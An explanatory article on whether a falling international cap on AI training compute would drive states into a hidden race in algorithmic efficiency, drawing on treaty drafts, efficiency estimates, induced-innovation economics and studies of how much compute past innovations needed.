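# Would a cap on AI computing power start a hidden race in algorithmic efficiency?

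## What is a tightening compute cap, and why would it have to keep falling?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on compute, the computing power used to develop or run artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, several groups have drafted international agreements based on such a limit. Most of these groups want to prevent or delay artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every intellectual task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They chose compute because states can find and count it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost a lot, use a lot of power and are made in only a few factories. Algorithms are harder to track because they can be stored in a file or remembered by a researcher.

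A tightening compute cap is a limit on AI computing power that the parties lower over time to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. When someone finds a better way to train a model, the same result takes fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits more capable models over time. Anyone who wants to hold AI at a given level with compute limits alone therefore has to keep lowering the cap. Because the cap restricts hardware but not algorithmic research, rival states might keep competing in secret by improving their algorithms.

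### Counting compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on real numbers. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and writers on the subject give the size of a computing cluster in H100-equivalents.

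A FLOP cap limits the total operations in a training run, while a hardware cap limits how many chips an actor may hold outside monitoring. The hardware cap helps enforce the FLOP cap, because a small hidden cluster needs a long time to finish a large forbidden run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the hardware cap at sixteen H100s. Under realistic but favourable conditions, it estimates, that many chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone cheating with them could easily pass the lower figure but would find the higher one impractical.

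### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It doubles when the same capability needs half the compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year (A starts at 1), and E is the compute needed to get the same result with base-year methods. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and methods three times as efficient as those of the base year, the model will be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and base-year methods.

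To hold effective compute, E, at its starting level, C has to fall by the same factor that efficiency, A, rises. If efficiency multiplies by g every year, the cap after t years is the original cap divided by g to the power t. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this means effective compute has been growing about twelvefold a year. A fixed cap removes the factor of four but leaves the factor of three, provided that efficiency keeps improving when compute does not grow.

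A tightening cap differs from the compute thresholds already in law. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to cover the largest current models, since those keep growing. A treaty meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability has to lower its cap over time.

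The identity is a simplification because it uses the same value of A for small and very large training runs. Some improvements are scale-dependent advances, meaning that their benefit changes with the amount of training compute, usually growing as compute increases. If most improvements were of this kind, lowering C would also lower A, and the cap would not have to fall so steeply.

### The proposals and their numbers

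*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest and plainest of the main drafts, and it proposes a tightening cap in the full sense. It would ban the development and use of systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. The parties would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year, and according to the treaty's summary, both thresholds will need to come down as algorithms improve.

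Scher and colleagues would also ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. They would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition. A technical body could lower the thresholds immediately where delay was a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The cap can therefore fall, but not automatically, and either government can block a reduction. To reduce the need to lower the cap, the drafters rely on research restrictions, which are treaty rules that ban or supervise work that would make AI more capable or more efficient.

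Two further proposals set higher ceilings. Anthony Aguirre proposes hard limits on the total computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof hardware caps that halt a chip once it passes a set number of operations. Ansari says this kind of on-chip metering still needs research and development and has no working prototype.

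Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the numbers in *How to Catch a GPU*. Their column for Scher and colleagues matches the text of the agreement. Their column for Miotti describes *A Narrow Path*, a plan he and others published in 2025, whose ceiling is a thousand times higher than that of his 2023 treaty. The table below lists the plan and the treaty separately, and takes its figures for *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre and Al Ramiah from Koopmanschap and Barten.

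| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Limit on speed or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty of 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | none in numbers |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
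| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |

Equal entries are not quite comparable because the operations are counted differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count in a 16-bit format, or count the operations actually performed if that total is higher.

The ceilings span a factor of a thousand. By the identity, that gap equals a little over six years of progress if efficiency triples each year, or just under four if it grows sixfold. On this reckoning, after some four to six years a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit what a fixed cap of 10²⁷ permits at the start. DeepSeek-V3 would already have been illegal under either of the drafts set at 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement adds that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher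 and colleagues defend the low starting point partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress, which would absorb a few years of gains.

The newest plan, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, takes the opposite approach. The project's scenario recommends a course it calls "Plan A". The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and AI companies would be open about nearly everything except their trained models, according to Axios' *First look*. In the project's *AI 2040* announcement, the slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

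Plan A limits the pace of AI without a falling compute cap, by holding back software progress (A) while letting compute (C) grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the growth in compute at about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, while software progress stands still, and at another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's ceilings on hardware rise over time, and a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, defends this growth as good so long as states coordinate. Forethought objects that if the deal broke down, the stock of chips would make any later jump in software far more violent.

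That plan matters here mainly as a contrast. A commenter on the announcement proposed a variant, "Plan A*", that is closer to the regime at issue because it would heavily restrict the supply of compute while algorithms continued to improve, though at a slower pace. The commenter guessed, without a supporting calculation, that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

### How fast does efficiency rise?

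Everything about the slope of a tightening cap depends on g, the yearly gain in efficiency, and the estimates disagree by a wide margin.

Scher and colleagues use the lowest of the common estimates, that the operations needed to train an AI to a given level of capability fall by a factor of about three each year. They take it from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho. This rate is an average, and progress sometimes jumps. Ho's team estimated that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. A cap lowered each year at the average rate would have fallen far behind in such a year.

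A later estimate of the rate is roughly twice as high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). It assumes that a model's capability equals k × log(training FLOP) + b, where k is how strongly capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. It estimates k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b had been rising by 0.297 a year. A higher b lets a model reach the same capability with less compute, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

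This figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If compute adds little capability, algorithms must account for more of the observed progress, and the estimate rises sharply. The first two LLaMA families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while the third, LLaMA 3.1, implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues can't explain the third result and are suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to drop it. A value of 1, the bottom of the interval, would mean that efficiency isn't improving and a cap would never have to fall.

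The estimate also depends on which models are chosen. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. They also assumed that progress is the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test it, though they note that compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. This missing data is a problem for a treaty that pushes training down toward 10²¹ FLOP, since progress there may be slower than the estimate implies.

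People also cite higher figures, of 16 to 60 times a year, for a narrower quantity, which is how fast the compute needed for a known capability falls after some developer first reaches it. Catching up should be quicker than pushing ahead, because the follower knows the capability is possible, may have the leader's published methods, and may be able to train on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data because the final training run of such a model understates the compute behind it. The low end of the catch-up range, 16 times a year, still falls inside their interval, so using it as a fast case doesn't stretch the evidence far.

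The rate a treaty should use depends on its purpose. The frontier figures of three- to sixfold are the natural guide for a treaty meant to stop anyone from going beyond the best AI that exists when it is signed. A treaty meant to stop others from reproducing that AI with little compute needs the catch-up rate, so its cap must drop faster.

### Three years under a falling cap

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the parties want to hold effective compute constant for three years. The new ceiling is the old cap divided three times by the yearly efficiency gain. The last column scales the timing Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s, the largest cluster their agreement leaves unmonitored.

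| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after three years | Time for the cap to halve | Time for 16 H100s to reach the three-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 7.6 months | 27 days |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 4.6 months | 3.4 days |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 3 months | about 4 hours |

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold for banned training runs would have to fall below 10²² FLOP by the end of the third year, into the range where the agreement currently requires no reporting. Someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could then complete a banned run in three or four days. The hardware cap would therefore have to shrink too. To keep the original margin, in which an unmonitored cluster needs two years for a forbidden run, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall after three years to about 0.6 if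 efficiency improved threefold a year, or 0.07 if it improved sixfold. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the second figure is less than one ordinary machine. Scher and colleagues write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

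Enforcement fails before that point. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more when nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Each cut in the cap extends the treaty to smaller and more ordinary buildings.

The timing of reviews is also a problem. Miotti's treaty provides for a review at least once a year. Under an unchanged cap, effective compute would grow threefold, or sixfold, between yearly reviews. Delegates could set the cap for the efficiency they expect at the end of the year, but they would then be negotiating over a forecast whose published interval runs from 1 to 50. A state that had privately made an algorithm much more efficient would know better than the others how low the cap should be, and would have good reason not to tell them.

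This arithmetic assumes that g would stay the same under a cap. The existing estimates can't test that, because they come from years when compute was growing fast, including the experiment compute that researchers use to try out ideas before the final training run. A cap tight enough to matter might slow algorithmic progress, in which case the cap wouldn't have to fall as fast.

### From a falling cap to a hidden race

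Scher and colleagues justify their research restrictions by pointing out that capability rises with both compute and algorithms, so that limiting one leaves the other open. The case for a hidden race starts there and goes a good deal further than they do. As a chain, it runs like this:

1. **Effort shifts.** Once the cap binds, a state that still wants stronger AI moves people and money into algorithmic efficiency.
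2. **Progress continues.** The research pays off even though the state can run few large experiments.
3. **The work is hidden.** States stop publishing, and some set up covert projects, AI programmes that they conceal from the other parties. One of them may gain a hidden efficiency lead, an advantage in algorithmic efficiency that its rivals do not know about.
4. **The ranking of states changes.** Talented researchers come to count for more and large stocks of chips for less, so the states that gain from a cap are not the ones that lead without it.
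5. **Signing and trust change.** Governments foresee this when they decide whether to join. Those that do join have to worry about breakout, a rapid move by another party from apparent compliance to a decisive advance in capability.

None of the proposals above makes the whole argument, and some of its links matter more than others. If the second link fails, most of what comes after it weakens, since a state cannot hide a lead it could not build. If only the third fails, the race in algorithms still happens, but the parties can watch it and lower the cap to match.

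## Why would a binding cap move effort into algorithms?

A developer who wants a more capable model can spend money on compute or on research that gets more out of each operation. Without a cap, it makes sense to split the budget so that the last million dollars buys about the same gain in effective compute either way. Once the developer uses all the compute that a binding cap allows, spending another million on chips adds nothing to the largest legal training run. The developer can then raise effective compute only by improving the algorithms or the training data.

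That explains why a cap would change the mix of spending. It is harder to say whether total research spending would grow, because a cap could also shrink the business that funds it.

### When a cap binds

A cap binds only if it is lower than what a developer would otherwise use. The ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* would have held back almost nobody at the start of 2026, when the largest training runs were only approaching that size, as Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. A developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP and who scaled up fourfold a year would reach the ceiling in a little over three years. If the parties also lowered the ceiling threefold a year, the developer would reach it in just under two. A developer who expected this would have reason to start research on algorithmic efficiency early.

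A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would immediately constrain anyone able to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, but not a state with too few chips to reach the cap. That state would have the same reasons as before to improve its algorithms, plus any alarm at seeing its rivals improve theirs.

The effect also depends on the kind of cap. If the cap limits single training runs, a developer can still put the money it saves into running finished models or into many smaller experiments. A hardware cap restricts more of these uses and so encourages efficiency more strongly, but it also leaves researchers with less hardware for experiments.

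### Scarcity and invention

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input to production becomes expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A compute cap resembles a steep price rise because a developer at the limit would pay well above the market price for more operations but can't legally buy them.

Energy provides one of the best tests because the oil crises of the 1970s raised prices suddenly. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded. The working paper of the same title, Popp (1999), describes the design. Popp sorted patents into 22 fields, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering waste heat from factories. He then estimated how each field's yearly share of all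 successful American patent applications moved with energy prices. Using shares kept a general rise or fall in patenting from distorting the result. He also allowed for government research spending and for the quality of the knowledge inventors could build on, which he judged by how often later patents cited earlier ones.

Inventors responded quickly to higher energy prices. Solar patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, gives the main published result as a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a 10% rise in energy prices raised energy patenting by about 3.5%. More than half of the effect came within five years. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same response in 18 industrial countries over 30 years, where a 10% rise in the average energy price of the previous five years was associated with 3.4% more green inventions.

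So the effect is real but modest. If Popp's elasticity held for AI, and a cap acted like a tenfold rise in the price of compute, work on saving compute would slightly more than double. This extrapolates well beyond the price changes he studied.

The effect also faded. Patenting in most of the energy fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Newer energy patents drew fewer citations than older ones, which suggests that they were less useful to later inventors. In the working paper, he also suspected that part of the first wave came "off the shelf", from ideas that inventors already had but could not sell while energy was cheap. If AI developers have a similar stock of neglected ideas, a new cap would bring a quick burst of efficiency gains followed by slower progress.

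A harder problem for the analogy is that most of this evidence concerns prices, while a cap is a legal limit. Popp (2019) reviews two studies of car patents in *Environmental policy and innovation*. Both found that higher fuel prices led to more invention. The elasticity was 0.238 in the first study and about 0.98 in the second, which looked at clean technologies such as electric cars. But fuel-economy standards did not spur invention in the first study, and emissions rules had little effect in the second. The rules may have been too loose to bind.

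There is one case of a real cap, the American limit on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. Before 1990, the law required most new plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced this rule with a limited supply of tradable emission permits. Popp reports that patenting on scrubbers was higher before the permits than after. Under the new law a plant could switch to low-sulphur coal or buy permits, so fewer firms needed a better scrubber. However, the new inventions were more useful. Under the old rule nobody gained by removing more than 90%, and inventors had worked only on making scrubbers cheaper to run. After 1990 scrubbers began to remove more of the sulphur.

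For AI, this suggests that a cap moves effort into algorithms only to the extent that developers lack an easier way around it. A compute treaty with no trading would leave them fewer legal ways around the cap than the permit scheme did. They could illegally keep a hidden stock of chips, but that would take money from the same budget as research.

### A proposal that wants the effect

Bornstein and Bedi want induced innovation in AI because, they argue, the industry's reliance on scale increases emissions and shuts out academics and small companies. Their reasons don't involve superintelligence. They take the efficient models that DeepSeek built under American export controls as a sign that scarcity encourages efficiency. In their scheme, a regulator would give each large company a free yearly allowance of power for running its models. A company that needed less could sell the surplus or save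 it for later.

Their proposal supports the argument for a race in algorithms less than its title suggests. It caps only the running of models for customers, and they fear that a cap on development, the kind at issue here, would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

Their mathematics does not show an increase in research either. They suppose that a company using x operations gets a benefit of −x^(−k), which rises toward zero as x grows, and pays a price a for each operation. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company can also sell each unused operation at a price b, the best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. With k = 1 and both prices at 0.01, for example, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7. But k, which stands for how much performance each operation yields, is fixed, so the company cannot improve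 it by paying for research. The theorem proves that companies would use less compute, as one would expect when compute costs more.

The allowance formula might even discourage better algorithms. It multiplies the number of operations a company uses by a benchmark for the power each operation should need. If the company buys chips that need less power per operation, it has surplus allowance to sell. Finding an algorithm that needs fewer operations also frees some power at first, but the company's next allowance will be smaller if the regulator bases allowances on past use, as the European carbon market does.

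A tightening compute cap has the same flaw, but worse. If the parties learn of a threefold gain in efficiency and divide the cap by three, the developer that found it ends up with the same effective compute as before. It benefits only while the others don't know about the gain or haven't yet lowered the cap.

### Why a cap might discourage research

Compute and efficiency each make the other more valuable, which weakens the simple argument that scarce compute pushes effort into algorithms. In an essay of early 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, argued that better algorithms increase spending on compute. They make every large training run yield more, so developers want larger runs. They also make AI services cheaper and better, and where those services can replace human labour, customers buy so many more of them that total spending rises. Epoch AI also noted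 that spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithmic progress was rapidly cutting the cost of training. This is good evidence that efficiency does not always reduce spending, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase, since high hopes for AI could have driven both the spending and the algorithmic progress.

Epoch's essay is about markets without a cap, but if better algorithms are most valuable to developers who can scale up, then a ban on scaling up removes part of the reward for finding them. This is especially true of scale-dependent advances, because a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP gains little from a method that becomes useful at 10²⁶.

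Epoch allows for an exception. American spending on computers grew to about 1% of the economy by 2000 and then declined as a share, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. If the market for AI became saturated in the same way, a method that halved the compute needed would mainly reduce spending on compute.

*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2009) shows that scarcity of an input encourages technological advance if better technology makes an extra unit of that input less valuable, and discourages it if better technology makes an extra unit more valuable. The paper is about labour, but the mathematics applies to any input. A machine that takes over a worker's tasks can make an extra worker less valuable. Most standard models of economic growth assume that better technology makes an extra worker more valuable, so in them scarce labour slows progress.

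This condition takes a simple form when effective compute is E = C × A. Let V(E) be the value of effective compute to the developer. Extra compute makes efficiency more valuable when V′(E) + E × V″(E) is positive, meaning that each doubling of E is worth more than the one before. A cap then discourages research, whereas it encourages research if each doubling is worth less than the one before.

Epoch's essay predicts that AI will become far more valuable once it can do most remote work, so later doublings would be worth more than earlier ones. A company that shares this view has less reason to do research under a low cap than one that thinks AI is close to saturation, because the cap puts the most valuable part out of reach. Bornstein and Bedi's formula for the benefit of compute fits the view that AI is close to saturation. If the companies in their model had been able to pay for research,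 a limit on compute would have increased that research, but only because of the formula they chose.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of money, compute costs 1 per unit, and algorithmic efficiency equals research spending to the power of 0.25. Doubling research spending then makes the algorithms 19% more efficient. The developer does best by spending 80 on compute and 20 on research. A compute cap of 90 would not bind, so it would change nothing. A cap of 40 would free 40 units of money for research or other uses.

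A state determined to spend its whole budget on AI puts everything the cap stops it from spending on compute into research. A company stops when another unit of research would bring in less than it costs, and keeps the rest of the money. The table shows one such state and three companies. The companies differ only in how much they gain from successive doublings of effective compute, and each would choose the same 80/20 split without a cap.

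| Developer | Research without a cap | Research under a cap of 40 | Effective compute under the cap, as a share of the uncapped level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, each doubling worth 1.4 times the last | 20 | 14 | 45% |
| Company, each doubling worth the same | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Company, each doubling worth 0.7 times the last | 20 | 27 | 54% |
| State that spends all 100 units | 20 | 60 | 66% |

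The first company cuts its research by nearly a third. The state triples its research but recovers only about a third of the effective compute it lost to the cap.

The result for the state depends on its budget. If a weaker economy or an unwilling parliament cut the total from 100 units to 60, research spending would fall back to 20, its level before the cap, and a deeper cut would push it lower. Legal risk could also reduce the amount of research. If restrictions doubled the cost of all research, the second company would still spend 20 but get half as much done. The state, with its full budget of 100, would spend 60 and get 30 units' worth, still more than the 20 it got before the cap.

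The return on research affects how well the cap works more than it affects how far effort shifts. If doubling research spending doubled efficiency, the state would spend 50 on research even without a cap. The cap of 40 would raise this only to 60 and would reduce the state's effective compute by just 4%. So a large shift of money into algorithms doesn't prove that a state is escaping the cap.

Most of the shift in spending toward research comes when the cap first binds, and each further tightening moves less money. When the cap drops from 20 to 10, the state's research spending rises from 80 to 90, while its effective compute falls from 35% to 18% of the uncapped level.

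These figures are only an illustration. The example uses the same return to research whether the developer has 80 units of compute or 10, which favors research. If researchers need large experiments to make progress, a lower cap would also reduce that return.

### Companies and frightened states

Companies do research because they expect to sell the result. If a treaty banned stronger models, companies could no longer sell them, and investors may leave. Some commercial research would continue because companies would still profit from running the permitted models more cheaply, much as scrubber makers kept cutting costs when nobody paid them to remove more sulphur. Some of those savings would also help with training, but the incentive to find them would be weaker than the present incentive to build the best model.

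A state that fears a rival does not need a market. Bornstein and Bedi cite a White House document of 2025 that treats global dominance in AI as a matter of national security, and a government that thinks this way can pay for research out of taxes. What it cares about is its effective compute compared with its rival's:

E₁ / E₂ = (C₁ / C₂) × (A₁ / A₂)

Without a cap, a state with worse algorithms can make up for them by buying more chips. If both states use all the compute that the treaty allows, C₁ and C₂ are equal, and the states' effective compute differs only if their algorithms do. A state whose algorithms are twice as good then has twice the other's effective compute, whether the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²². This is the best reason to expect that a cap would push states toward algorithmic research, and it does not weaken when profits disappear or the parties tighten the cap.

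This argument assumes that a lead is worth having at the level the cap permits. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a state with a threefold lead could train the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3, a model that already existed when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. A government might not spend much money or take much risk for that. It would see more value in a hundredfold lead, or in algorithms it could run on far more hardware if the treaty collapsed. A government preparing for a collapse would still value methods that help only at large scale, even though no company working under the cap could profit from them.

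## How much algorithmic progress is possible with little compute?

In the worked example above, a determined state triples its research spending when a cap takes effect. How much progress that money buys depends on how much compute researchers need to find a better algorithm. If a few chips are enough, a cap on large training runs hardly slows them. If they have to test ideas at close to full size, the cap also limits algorithmic progress, and much of the extra money is wasted.

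### What past innovations cost to find

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first empirical study of this question. Barnett works at MIRI, which published the agreement by Scher and colleagues. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 models or in DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because both companies had described their training in detail. All 36 innovations concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

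For each innovation, Barnett added up the estimated operations used for every model in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also worked out the speed of the hardware from the number and type of chips. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them briefly without training a full model.

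Barnett also found that a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The result looks different when the innovations are sorted by date. This table counts the entries in his catalogue that fit under each of four limits on total operations.

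| Limit on total operations | Innovations before 2024 (28) | Innovations of 2024 (8) | All (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10²² FLOP | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 26 | 3 | 29 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 | 8 | 36 |

Only one of the eight innovations from 2024 used less than 10²² FLOP. Barnett found that the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year and the hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold, excluding innovations that needed almost no operations. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain all of this growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

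But researchers may use more compute than they need. At least six of the eight innovations from 2024 come from DeepSeek's or Meta's own papers, and a company about to spend millions on a training run has good reason to test a method at large scale first. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for different kinds of improvement.

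Barnett could estimate hardware for only 23 innovations, 14 of which fit within eight H100s. He classes seven of the other nine as techniques for spreading training over many chips, which are of little use to someone with only eight. However, none of the innovations from 2024 has a hardware estimate, so the most demanding cases are missing.

He also lists reasons why the true costs were higher than his figures:

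- Papers report the experiments that worked and leave out most of the failures.
- Other researchers often had to confirm later that a method still worked in larger models.
- Each innovation built on earlier work, whose compute he does not count.
- Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep many of their methods secret, and these may have needed larger experiments.

The experiments would need little compute even if the reported figures were far too low. All the experiments in the catalogue used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, half of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Based on the timing Scher and colleagues give, eight H100s could repeat them all in six years. If failures and later checks made the true total ten times larger, eight H100s would need sixty years, but a thousand would need about six months.

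### An advance that looks worthless in a small run

Barnett counts each innovation once, which gives the transformer the same weight as a minor refinement. Researchers compare the value of innovations using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the gain from a new training method vary with the size of the training run. They define f(C) so that a model trained the new way with C / f(C) operations performs as well as a model trained the old way with C operations. If f is the same at every size, one test with little compute is enough to measure the gain. But if f grows with C, which makes the method a scale-dependent advance, such a test underestimates the gain in larger runs.

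Their main example is the switch from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the transformer. They trained small models of both kinds, with up to 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and measured how the prediction error fell as compute rose. After subtracting the error that no model could avoid, they fitted these curves:

LSTM error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

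The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. If we set the two errors equal and solve for the compute each design needs, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain at the weaker of two performance levels and a 29-fold gain at the stronger. They extrapolated gains of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and about 352-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023.

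Now suppose someone invents a design whose advantage over today's best method grows at the same rate, but which doesn't match it until 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Compute used by the old method | Gain from the new design |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.28 (it needs 3.6 times as much compute) |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 13 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 48 |

An inventor who could run trials of only 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably drop the design. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it would look like a waste of effort. A cap can therefore keep even the inventor from recognizing an advance, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute make such improvements harder to discover and to use.

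Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale and compute-dependent if most of its benefit comes at large scale. They tested several advances in two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent methods for more efficient attention (the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others) did harm in the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 is break-even. In the larger model, the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96.

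These tests are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The larger model was still tiny, and neither method clearly beat the baseline in that model. The figures also fit badly with the definition of gain that Sanderson and colleagues use. Both methods ended with a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, so their gains there should have been at least 1. A package of three compute-independent improvements had a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. A hidden laboratory limited to small trials could therefore also make the opposite mistake and keep methods that help less as models grow.

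Henry Josephson, a member of the same team, says that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. Barnett's catalogue partly supports this. The experiments behind DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, took more than 10²³ FLOP. Those behind rotary position embedding, a compute-independent way to keep track of word order, took less than 10²⁰. But the transformer, the most valuable advance of all, was among those that took the least compute. In 2017 it already had a large lead over its rivals in runs that eight H100s could now repeat in under two hours.

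Researchers can also get around the problem by testing a design at several small sizes to see whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which are older and slower than H100s. It is harder to know how far the growth continues. Their estimate of all the efficiency gains up to 2023 was 3,360-fold, but it ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction. Researchers under a tight cap could tell that a design was promising without knowing whether it would cut the compute needed for a large run by a factor of five or fifty.

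### How much of past progress came from scale

Gundlach and colleagues build the 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 out of three parts. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text contributes 3.7, and everything else they include contributes 2.6. The first two are scale-dependent and together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

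In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho's team had credited the transformer with a much smaller share, about 20% of the gains from algorithms, also on a logarithmic scale. They noted that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it did.

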